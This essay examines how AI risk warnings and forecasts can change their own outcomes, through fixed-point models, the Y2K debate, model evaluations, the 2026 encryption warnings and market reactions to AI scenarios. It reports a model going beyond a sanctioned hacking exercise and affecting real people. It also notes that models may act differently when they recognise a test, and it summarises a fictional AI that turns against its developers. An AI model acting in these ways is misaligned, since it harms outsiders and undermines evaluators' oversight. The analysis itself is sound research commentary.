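# Self-defeating AI risk warnings and AI forecasts that change their own outcome

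## How a prediction can change what it predicts

A public forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) can change the event it describes, because people act on it. In May 2023, several hundred AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If governments believe the signatories and respond with effective safeguards, the risk falls, no catastrophe follows, and the signatories seem to have exaggerated. In April 2025, a small group of forecasters published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI overtakes human experts before the end of 2027. An investor who finds the scenario convincing has a reason to pay for more chips and researchers now, which may make this happen sooner. A legislator who reads the same scenario may want to slow the companies down, so the net effect of publishing it is hard to predict.

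A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that becomes more likely to come true because people act on it, and a self-defeating prophecy is one that becomes less likely to come true for the same reason. The American sociologist Robert Merton coined the first term and illustrated it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with a parable about a bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent. Depositors queue for their money, the queues frighten other depositors, and within days the bank becomes insolvent. Merton thought this happened only in human affairs, since astronomers' predictions don't change the orbit of Halley's comet. He had already given a general account of such effects in a 1936 paper on the unanticipated consequences of social action. The 1948 essay mentions the self-defeating case only in a footnote, under the name "suicidal prophecy".

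Merton's definition requires the prophecy to start out as a false belief, which is hard to apply to AI because nobody knows when a given milestone would have arrived if forecasters had said nothing. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, replaced this requirement with a test of whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome. The belief that powerful AI is close would pass this test if it led investors to fund AI and the funding made powerful AI arrive sooner. If powerful AI would have arrived on the same date with sceptical investors, the forecast was correct but did not affect the date. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistakenly take the outcome as proof that the belief was true from the start. This second condition seems too strict for AI, where many investors know that their money affects the date.

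Computer scientists use a wider term, performativity, for any effect a prediction has on what it predicts. Publishing a performative forecast makes the outcome either more or less likely. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a road will be quiet, which sends drivers onto it.

### Warnings and forecasts

People who make predictions about AI often leave out what they assume about everyone else's behaviour. Take the sentence "AI will cause a catastrophe by 2040". The speaker might mean any of the following (the numbers are only illustrative):

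- As a warning: "If companies and governments take no further action, AI will cause a catastrophe by 2040."
- As an all-things-considered forecast: "Counting the safeguards that people will probably adopt, some of them in response to forecasts like this one, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 is 10%."
- As a conditional forecast: "If governments adopt no new safeguards, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 is 30%. If they require outside testing of the most capable models, it is 5%."

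If those two policies are the only possibilities and the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that governments will require testing, the overall figure is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. A campaign that made a testing requirement more likely would lower the overall figure without changing the 30% or the 5%.

This is the main attraction of conditional forecasts, and the blog essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends them for this reason. The essay suggests that some of the enormous disagreement about AI risk may come from people assuming different responses without saying so. For example, one person may expect strict regulation and another none. It also uses Stefan Schubert's term "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency to underestimate how far society will adapt to a danger. Climate scientists, similarly, often sound gloomier in the popular media than in their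 papers. The essay attributes this to their fear that a forecast that assumes emission cuts would weaken the pressure to make them.

Conditional forecasts don't completely avoid this problem. If governments hear "30%" and still do nothing, that may be because reassuring evidence has since appeared. The risk could then be lower than a forecaster would estimate by simply assuming that governments do nothing.

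### The preparedness paradox

If a warning works, the harm stays small, and people may then conclude that the danger was always small. This is called the preparedness paradox. For example, when a levee holds for decades, residents behind it come to believe the land does not flood, and build on it. In arguments about AI, the usual example is Y2K, the Year 2000 computer problem.

The preparedness paradox and the self-defeating prophecy often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that helps prevent the outcome it describes. In the preparedness paradox, people later conclude that a danger was never serious because preparation averted the harm. If engineers reinforce a weak dam without any public warning, the neighbours may later decide that it was never weak. The public may also heed a warning and correctly remember that it saved them.

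Many people call the preparedness paradox the "prevention paradox". The label spread during the COVID-19 pandemic, when critics questioned restrictions because the predicted wave of infections had not come. But the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose had already described a different prevention paradox in 1981, which does not involve a prediction that changes its own outcome. Rose observed that most cases of a disease can arise among people at low or moderate risk, because there are so many of them. If a million people each face a risk of 1 in 1,000, about 1,000 will fall ill, compared with about 200 among ten thousand people who each face a risk of 1 in 50. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* gives the example of alcohol, where moderate drinkers account for more of the total disease burden than heavy drinkers do. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* quotes Rose's conclusion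 that a measure can greatly benefit a population but offer very little to each person who takes part.

### Three response curves

Suppose a forecaster announces that an outcome has probability p. The response curve R gives the outcome's true probability, R(p), after people have heard the announcement and reacted. The announcement is self-consistent if it is still correct after publication, which means that R(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a value of p a fixed point.

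Suppose first that a danger's true probability is 0.6 − 0.5p, where p is the published forecast. If the forecaster announces 0, nobody takes precautions and the risk is 0.6. A forecaster who works this out privately and then publishes 0.6 will be wrong, because the alarm cuts the true probability to 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Publishing 0.3 would also be wrong, because people would relax and the risk would rise to 0.45. The only forecast that stays correct once published is 0.4, the solution of p = 0.6 − 0.5p. In this case, a forecaster who kept revising would approach 0.4 through 0.6, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.375, with each error half the size of the one before. The all-things-considered forecast is therefore 0.4, though the forecaster can also correctly give 0.6 as the risk if people take no precautions.

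If optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, an AI milestone's true probability might be 0.2 + 0.6p, where p is the announced forecast. A forecast of 0.5 is then self-consistent, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. An enthusiast who announces 0.8 raises the true probability to 0.68 and looks like a decent forecaster, even though the probability would have been only 0.2 if everyone had heard that the milestone was impossible.

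Finally, a government might act only if the announced risk is at least 0.5, and its action might cut the true risk from 0.6 to 0.1. Any announcement below 0.5 is then too low, because the risk stays at 0.6, and any announcement of 0.5 or more is too high, because the risk falls to 0.1. No announcement is correct, and a forecaster who keeps revising to match the resulting risk will alternate between 0.6 and 0.1 forever.

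### When a correct announcement exists

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this sort of feedback ruled out reliable public forecasts of the economy. Two papers replied with formal proofs in 1954. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) considered market prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon considered election forecasts, where a published poll may lead voters to join the winning side or rally to the losing one. Both papers use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains that the proofs require the forecast quantity to stay within fixed limits and the response to the forecast to be continuous, meaning that it has no jumps.

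For a single probability, the argument can be made with a drawing, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner credit to Simon. The drawing is a square with the announced probability p along the bottom and the true probability R(p) up the side, both running from 0 to 1. The two are equal along the diagonal. The response curve starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, because R(0) cannot be less than 0. It ends on the right edge, at or below the diagonal, because R(1) cannot be more than 1. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and wherever it does, R(p) = p. The argument does not apply to the government with a threshold, because its curve drops from 0.6 to 0.1 at p = 0.5, jumping from above the diagonal to below it without touching it.

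The theorem establishes that a correct announcement exists but doesn't identify it. To find it, the forecaster must know the response curve, including how far people will believe the announcement. Suppose the public reacts to the danger in the first example only half as strongly, so that the true probability is 0.6 − 0.25p. The self-consistent forecast is then 0.48 instead of 0.4. Palacio-Vera calls these information requirements stringent, but partly relaxes them with a model in which people revise their expectations after each error. If enough people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, a correct public forecast is possible even when the forecaster doesn't know how much the public believes it. If nearly everyone copies everyone else, as in a bank run, the forecaster's credibility becomes the main obstacle.

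There may also be more than one self-consistent forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI system that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. On the paper's response curve, a probability of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 would be correct once published. Accuracy alone gives no reason to choose 0.1, although depositors would prefer it. There is only one self-consistent forecast if any change in the announced probability moves the true probability by at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of that change. The danger and milestone curves meet this condition, with fractions of 0.5 and 0.6 respectively, so each has only one.

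The more serious question is whether real responses are continuous. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that critics of the 1954 result, including Henshel, think smooth response curves misdescribe social life and conclude that the theorem rarely applies. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. However, a reader who commented on *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* argued that discontinuous responses are a pathological case, such as a friend deliberately trying to thwart a prediction of their half-marathon time.

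The jump doesn't seem so pathological for AI policy, since a legislature either passes a bill or doesn't. But the forecaster's uncertainty can still smooth the curve because, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, a forecaster can average over any unknown factor that affects the outcome. Suppose the government's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The chance of action then rises steadily as the announced risk p increases over that range, the risk as the forecaster sees it becomes 1.6 − 2.5p, and an announcement of about 0.46 is self-consistent. This consistency is delicate, because announcing 0.50 instead would lower the risk to 0.35, so a slip of 0.04 produces an error of 0.15. An official who knew the real threshold would also think 0.46 was wrong, because for that official the risk is either 0.6 or 0.1.

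Forecasters can also handle a jump in the response curve by randomising what they announce. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can always find a randomised rule whose predictions match outcomes on average, even when the curve has such a jump. The guarantee covers averages over many cases, so it is of limited use for a single AI catastrophe. Perdomo also showed that a rule can pass demanding tests of this average match while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

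The government with a threshold of exactly 0.5 shows how poor such a rule can be. If the forecaster faces many separate dangers of this type and announces 0.499 for four out of five of them and 0.5 for the rest, the dangers come true at a rate of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. That is almost exactly the average announcement, but the government has acted on only a fifth of the dangers. A forecaster who announced 0.5 every time would have given the wrong probability for every danger, but the government would have acted on all of them, cutting the rate to 0.1.

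## Would successful AI warnings look like false alarms?

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so in 2000 they would read "00" as 1900. This could cause errors in any calculation that compared dates on either side of the new year, such as working out a person's age or checking whether a bank card had expired.

Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing these faults, and then very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some people who worry about AI see Y2K as a disaster that warnings averted, while many who don't worry see it as an expensive panic and expect AI risk to turn out the same way.

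### Two readings of Y2K

In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, the software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017) argues that the danger was real and that engineers removed most of it in time. The best evidence comes from organisations that tested their systems by setting the clocks forward. When Chrysler did this at its Sterling Heights assembly plant in 1997, the security system stopped letting anyone in or out, and the time clocks failed, so the company couldn't have paid its staff. A Swedish nuclear utility ran the same test in 1998, and the reactor's computers failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. Other checks found that Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired and that some ships would have lost steering control.

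Engineers also missed some faults. Thomas lists 15 reactor shutdowns after the date change, in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. The worst British case was a pathology system in nine hospitals, which started getting pregnant women's dates of birth wrong in January 2000. More than 150 women received incorrect results from screening for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests.

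In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) accepts that repairs prevented some minor problems but concludes that most of the spending was wasted. Worldwide, that spending may have reached US$500 billion. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy. Yet Italy fared about as well as the countries that had spent heavily, and so did the many small firms that had done nothing.

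Quiggin also thinks the evidence was clear before 2000 arrived. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and the consultancy Gartner expected 35% of all failures to occur in 1999. Since nobody reported the failure of a critical system that year, he argues, the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. It seems too quick to me to apply this to every kind of system. Accounting software processes future dates and so fails early, but a machine that uses only the current date fails on the day itself, so the Swedish reactor would have run normally throughout 1999.

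Quiggin's alternative was "fix on failure", which meant checking the few systems that must never stop and repairing everything else only if it broke. In surveys before the date change, over 70% of American companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had noticed almost none of them. But managers had little reason to choose this cheaper policy. They could face a lawsuit if they waited and something broke, but they were safe if they overspent, because advocates of the repairs could credit the work if nothing went wrong.

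People usually answer that Italy benefited from other countries' repairs. Suppliers corrected products that they sold everywhere, and an article in The Conversation makes the same point about South Korea, Russia and small businesses. Early starters also paid to develop automated tools, which Thomas says cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few pennies. Italy also prepared to some extent. One estimate puts its spending at $2.5 billion, or $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States.

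Quiggin has two replies. First, if the danger lay in huge numbers of devices that each needed checking, other countries' work could not have saved Italy. Second, if that work did save Italy, Australia should have waited too. I find the second reply convincing for much of the late spending, but not every country could have waited, since somebody had to pay for the tools and the corrected products.

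The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. Thomas agrees that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat, and describes suppliers who refused to certify equipment that had never contained a clock. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates. Only 4% of those, or about three devices, had a fault. That was a small number for so much testing, but Kraft didn't know beforehand which controllers were faulty, and a fault could have meant destroying food.

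The screening errors show that "fix on failure" is a reasonable policy only when people will notice a failure quickly and can undo the damage. The hospitals' software kept running but gave wrong answers, and the problem was discovered only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome.

Neither author was neutral. Thomas ran Deloitte's international Y2K services for several years, and Quiggin had argued in the press in 1999 that the bug might never cause problems.

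### What a quiet outcome proves

In a hypothetical set of 200 threats that look equally plausible beforehand, 100 are real and 100 are not. People try to prevent all of them. The 100 unreal threats never cause a disaster. If prevention works against 90 of the real ones, 190 threats cause no disaster, and 90 of these (47%) were real. If prevention works against only 20 of the real ones, 120 threats cause no disaster, and 20 of these (17%) were real.

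Someone who gives a threat a 50% chance of being real and then sees no disaster should lower that estimate to 47% if prevention would probably have worked, and to 17% if it probably wouldn't have. The absence of a disaster never raises the probability that the threat was real, so advocates are wrong to treat it as proof that they were right. Sceptics are also wrong to treat it as strong evidence against the threat when it follows a thorough repair effort.

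This is why people arguing about Y2K keep returning to Italy, which was poorly prepared. A real threat should have done visible damage in such places, so its absence is evidence against the threat. That evidence is weaker if other people's work protected them. If foreign repairs gave Italy a 50% chance of escaping a real threat, the lack of visible damage there in January 2000 should lower the probability that the threat was real only from 50% to 33%.

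Evidence from more unprepared countries doesn't necessarily help establish whether a threat was real. Suppose two of them each had a 20% chance of escaping a real threat. If their chances were independent, seeing both escape harm would lower the probability that the threat was real from 50% to about 4%. If the same corrected software protected both, the second country would add no evidence, and the probability would be 17%, the same as with one country.

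### Sleepwalk bias

These calculations depend on how well people would respond to a real threat, and sleepwalk bias leads us to underestimate that response. Schubert's *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) gives Y2K and past predictions of resource shortages as examples. One reason for the bias is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interrupt it. Speakers also switch between warnings and all-things-considered forecasts, sometimes with good reason. Saying "There will be a disaster if nobody acts" may not persuade anyone to act, since everybody knows that somebody will.

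Schubert does not claim that people always act in time. They are more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster if:

- it arrives too fast for them to react;
- they can't easily observe it, or can't tell whether it will happen;
- voters care more about other, more immediate problems;
- the people who need to act are in conflict, or each hopes that others will bear the cost;
- the problem is technically harder than it first seemed.

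Y2K met almost none of these conditions. Everyone knew the date, and a company that repaired its own payroll system got most of the benefit itself. AI could meet all five. Schubert suggests that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work, may be a danger that is hard to observe. AI companies also compete, so one that slows down to be careful may lose customers to one that doesn't. Sleepwalk bias is therefore a weaker reason for optimism about AI than it would seem from Y2K alone.

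Readers of the essay gave examples of the opposite mistake. In 1914 many people assumed diplomats would find a solution, and before 2008 many traders assumed central banks had recessions under control. Another reader pointed out that a fair test would need a representative sample of past warnings, which would be hard to assemble. Schubert replied that the claim was only about an average tendency, and the essay warns against relaxing because of it.

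### Crying wolf

Critics often accuse AI safety advocates of crying wolf. The journalist Kevin Roose has said that people are starting to discount the warnings because companies keep releasing new models and the world has not ended.

The main reply is that a false alarm requires a failed prediction, and the best-known warnings did not predict a catastrophe by any date that has passed. The 2023 extinction statement gave no date. In the same year, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, which runs until 2043. A call for regulation also isn't a prediction that disaster will follow without it, because people take precautions against harms they don't expect.

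This defence doesn't cover everything that advocates have said. In 2023 a non-profit, The Future Society, proposed strict controls on a class of models that included some trained with as few as 10²³ arithmetic operations. Developers had already released models above that level, and no catastrophe followed. This was a badly chosen threshold rather than a failed prediction, but I doubt a busy legislator would distinguish between the two.

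Sceptics also make the more serious charge that nothing could ever count against a warning defended this way. A warning with no date can't fail, and if advocates name a date and it passes quietly, they can appeal to the preparedness paradox and say the warning worked. I think this criticism is fair when someone brings up the paradox only afterwards and without evidence.

But anyone who invokes the paradox is claiming that a specific action prevented a specific harm, and people can check that claim. Defenders of the Y2K repairs can name the reactor that shut down and the missile that would not have fired. Someone who says that safeguards averted an AI catastrophe needs similar evidence, such as a model that behaves dangerously in tests without the safeguards and stops once developers add them.

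### Can evaluations replace the clock test?

Y2K had a fixed date and a known repair, and anyone could test for the problem by setting a computer's clock forward. Nobody knows when AI would become dangerous, and researchers have no agreed repair for a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The closest equivalent to the clock test is a model evaluation, in which researchers give a model tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves.

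Evaluations can reveal danger. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. This is a little like observing an unprepared country, but only partly, because the model still had its safety training. The institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in these tests, so if later tests produce no such incidents, the models may have improved or they may have had less opportunity to do harm.

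A reassuring result is harder to interpret. Before Mythos 5 was released, the evaluation group METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, which a payroll system could not do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists this among the limitations of its own evidence, along with the possibility that abilities or behaviour will change suddenly as models grow. Nobody can test a future model before it exists, whereas Chrysler could check for future failures by setting the date forward on its existing machines.

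The most serious warnings are about future models. Writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that catastrophic risk from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

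If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the absence of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence against a threat from future models. Suppose that, even if the threat is real, there was a 99% chance of no catastrophe by now because today's models are too weak. Someone who was 50% confident that the threat is real should then lower their confidence only to 49.7%. It would also be wrong to give safeguards much credit for the lack of a catastrophe.

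The limits on capability may not last long either. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

### The encryption warnings of 2026

A current case may lead to an argument like the one over Y2K. In November 2026 Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new "post-quantum" encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. *AI Raises Specter of a Cryptographic Y2K* (Daly, 2026) compared the possible cost to companies with the cost of the Y2K repairs. The attack in the research would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists, and a cryptography review group advised companies to keep moving to the new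 standards.

A separate warning followed on 2 December, when three US agencies, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on the same day the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they also advised businesses to move quickly.

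On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice research and don't affect the official US post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

This resembles Y2K more closely than most AI risks do, because the repair is known. But there is no fixed date, and outsiders have no way to test the claim. If companies replace the old encryption and nothing happens, people will probably argue about whether the warning was necessary. To settle that argument later, somebody would need to record several things now:

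- which algorithms are weak, how much computing an attack needs, and when each company found the weakness;
- a probability that attackers will break the old encryption by a stated date if organisations keep using it;
- which organisations have switched, and when. A Gartner analyst told Daly that only about 15% of the companies working with the firm had accepted the threat and begun to migrate;
- the cause of any break-in, since quantum computers also threaten much of the older encryption, and one large enough to break it might exist by 2029 or 2030.

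Anthropic and OpenAI have not named any algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. This is a sensible precaution, but it leaves most of the first item blank and makes the second very hard for outsiders to estimate. The companies could give a sealed description to a trusted third party or publish a digital fingerprint of one. Either option would keep the details secret for now while preventing the companies from changing their account later.

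METR faced a similar difficulty when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. In response, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. With a similar list for the encryption findings, later researchers would at least know what to ask for.

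Secrecy also makes the outcome harder to interpret. If attackers never discover the methods, organisations that ignored the warning may escape harm because the two companies kept them secret, much as Italy may have escaped because other countries did the repairs. Spies who break a code usually don't announce it, so attacks may have happened even if none are reported.

A mathematical weakness doesn't disappear when people stop using the algorithm. Once the old encryption is out of service, the companies could publish their methods, and outside researchers could try them on a retired system. This would show whether the weakness was real, but not whether anyone else would have found it in time to exploit it.

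## Do published AI forecasts move investment and policy?

People who follow AI disagree about how often forecasts change what investors and governments do, and much of the argument has been about one scenario.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents become good enough at programming to speed up its research. Early in 2027 China steals one of its models. Later that year the company finds signs that its newest AI is working against it, and a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they keep racing, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the other they slow down a little and, with a good deal of luck, keep control.

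### Three views of such forecasts

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, argues that people who warned about imminent superhuman AI sped AI up when they wanted to slow it down. He says that their announcements that language models were about to change the world gave the developers "essentially free publicity" from people who were at least nominally independent of the companies. Marcus also thinks the warnings helped convince the White House that the technology was critical to the nation's survival. He suspects that hype was part of the reason the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, reacted aggressively when Anthropic resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous drones.

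Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their goal is accuracy and that they are not recommending the scenario. In a footnote they reject mixing prediction with recommendation to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, and say they hope that what they depict does not happen. They did want people to read it. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a story feels more pressing than an abstract argument and gives other people something specific to disagree with. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, told 80,000 Hours that the world should see what many AI researchers expect.

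Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, objects in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* that such a smooth story makes the future look inevitable and hides the points at which people could change it. By Huang's account, Kokotajlo replied that he and his co-authors did not want a self-fulfilling prophecy and did not expect to have that much influence, which Huang thinks is probably an underestimate. The forecasters' hopes are good evidence that they are sincere, but an investor who reads the scenario as a reason to buy chips will still buy them.

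Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Powerless Predictions* that AI forecasts have too little influence. In Leicht's view, forecasts should inform political strategy, which should then lead to specific proposals and lobbying. Many people make forecasts and many people lobby, but almost nobody does the work in between. In 2023, for example, safety advocates proposed rules for models above a fixed amount of computing power without allowing for how quickly such thresholds would become imprecise. Leicht thinks this contributed to the veto of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

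Leicht's remedy is for each organisation to bet on one narrow prediction and prepare for it early, because political opportunities in AI open suddenly and close before an unprepared group can use them. For example, a group that expects AI to take jobs before it causes any catastrophe should ally itself with unions now, so that it has credibility when the layoffs come.

Marcus and Leicht could both be right, since a forecast that is useless to a lobbyist could still be very useful to a company raising money. Leicht is mainly describing people who want safer AI and fail to use their own forecasts, and concedes that the suspicion of self-fulfilling prophecy is "well-justified".

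### From belief to computing power

A forecast can speed up AI through investment only if it changes what investors or executives believe, they then spend more than they otherwise would have, the money buys more computing power, and the computing power produces better models.

The last step depends on scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the computing power used to train it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, published an early and influential set in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. On their curve, 1,000 times more computing power cuts a language model's error at predicting text by about 29%. People's beliefs about AI progress can change how soon somebody pays for the extra computing power, but not how much it reduces the error.

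Suppose a milestone needs 1,000 times more computing power than the largest models use today. If the power they use multiplies by g each year, the wait is log 1,000 ÷ log g years. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* put the growth at about 4 times a year in 2025, so the wait would be 5.0 years. If excited investors raised the growth to 5 times a year, the wait would be 4.3 years.

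The milestone would arrive eight months early only if investors kept up the faster pace until then. By that date, the leading developer would have 2.6 times as much computing power as it would have had at the slower pace. If the excitement lasted only one year and growth then returned to 4 times a year, the milestone would arrive about two months early.

The AI Futures Project made a similar point about tariffs. The analyst Azeem Azhar had estimated that American tariffs could raise the cost of a leading AI data centre by 15–17% or more, and the project replied that this was minimal next to growth of 4 times a year. By the same reasoning, a burst of publicity that produced a one-off 17% increase in computing power would bring the milestone forward by about six weeks. Marcus's argument therefore works only if forecasts have a lasting effect on the growth of spending, or attract something besides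 computing power. They might attract researchers, for instance, and Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed about half of AI progress at the time to better algorithms.

Extra money also doesn't always turn into computing power. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data-centre projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Data Center Watch count cited in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

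All these effects depend on human decisions. AI systems might also learn to misbehave from predictions of misbehaving AI, because developers train them on enormous amounts of public text.

### What investors respond to

Many people read a forecast without believing it, and people who say a forecast influenced them might have done the same thing without it. Showing that a forecast had an effect therefore requires estimating what would have happened if nobody had published it.

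This is difficult with investors because they hear so many forecasts. When AI 2027 appeared, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years. An outside forecast could add to the effect of those predictions only if investors discounted them as salesmanship and trusted the outsiders more. Marcus's case therefore depends heavily on the forecasters appearing independent.

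Investors certainly pay for expectations. In its reply to critics, the AI Futures Project pointed out that Safe Superintelligence, an AI start-up, was valued at $30 billion without having made a product. But its backers may have been betting on its co-founder Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, rather than on a published timeline. The same reply quotes Leicht's view that big technology companies are "taking a gamble on AI predictions" when they invest. That fairly describes any investment in future AI, but it leaves open whose predictions the companies are using.

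Forecasters and investors also watch the same news. Lifland told AXRP that the latest models and the revenue growth of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, might shorten the team's timelines. An investor could see the same revenue figures and buy shares without reading any forecast. So if timelines shorten and investment rises in the same month, one did not necessarily cause the other.

Share prices respond to what people say about AI as well as to the technology itself. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares the releases of two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after usage figures and outside analyses had circulated. Market commentators attributed part of the reaction to claims that DeepSeek had trained the model unusually efficiently. Such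 claims matter to investors partly because they imply a forecast of how many chips AI companies will buy. Prices reacted to Kimi K3 almost immediately. In both cases, other important news arrived in the same few days, so nobody can attribute the whole price movement to the model.

### The Citrini sell-off

The most dramatic candidate for an AI forecast that moved investment or policy is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay that Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, posted on Sunday 22 February 2026. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when AI agents have replaced huge numbers of office workers, who have stopped spending. The introduction calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

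The next day the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by more than 800 points. Small (2026) reported in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* that many companies mentioned in the essay did badly. The software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9%, and IBM lost 13%.

Commentators disagreed about the cause. DePorre (2026) called the essay the primary reason for the selling, while Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said it may have been a partial cause. TheStreet Pro noted that the financial media had spent most of the day blaming President Trump's attempts to preserve his tariffs, but said that tariffs had contributed less to the selling than fear of AI.

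Investors who sold IBM, CrowdStrike and Datadog shares may have been reacting to news about an AI product rather than to the essay. AllMind's *IBM's rout, 'ghost' GDP* links IBM's fall to Anthropic's suggestion that Claude Code could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that many IBM mainframes still run. It links the selling of CrowdStrike and Datadog to the same announcement.

An event study can sometimes separate such causes. Researchers estimate how a share would normally have moved with the wider market, and attribute the rest of its movement to the news. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) did this for AI news on 24 February. Attention rose across many companies, but only some of their prices fell sharply, which suggests that investors were distinguishing between business models instead of selling every company that AI might affect. However, the study's main window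 runs from the day before the news to the day after, so it includes the Monday of the Citrini sell-off, the tariff dispute and the COBOL announcement.

A cleaner test would compare companies in the essay with similar companies it left out. Monday's opening prices might also help, because investors had all of Sunday to read Citrini. If Anthropic's announcement came after trading opened, those prices would show the essay's effect without the announcement's.

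Even if Citrini's essay caused the entire fall, it did not necessarily make its own scenario more likely. A lower IBM share price would put office workers out of a job only indirectly, for example if executives tried to win investors back by replacing staff with AI, but the fright might also push governments to prepare for unemployment. It is also hard to see how the sell-off would have slowed AI development, since the best-known losers were companies that AI might displace. Within days, Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal that accused the essay of ignoring basic economics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*).

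The episode does weaken one defence of AI 2027. If Citrini moved the market at all, it did so despite saying plainly that it wasn't predicting anything. Readers can act on a vivid scenario without accepting how its writers describe it.

### Readers in government

Almost a million people visited AI 2027's website in the first few weeks, and Lifland told AXRP that the response was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He also believes that many readers came to think powerful AI could arrive quickly, and mentions people who are entering AI safety work because of the scenario. This is evidence that AI 2027 influenced careers and opinions, though it comes from one of its authors.

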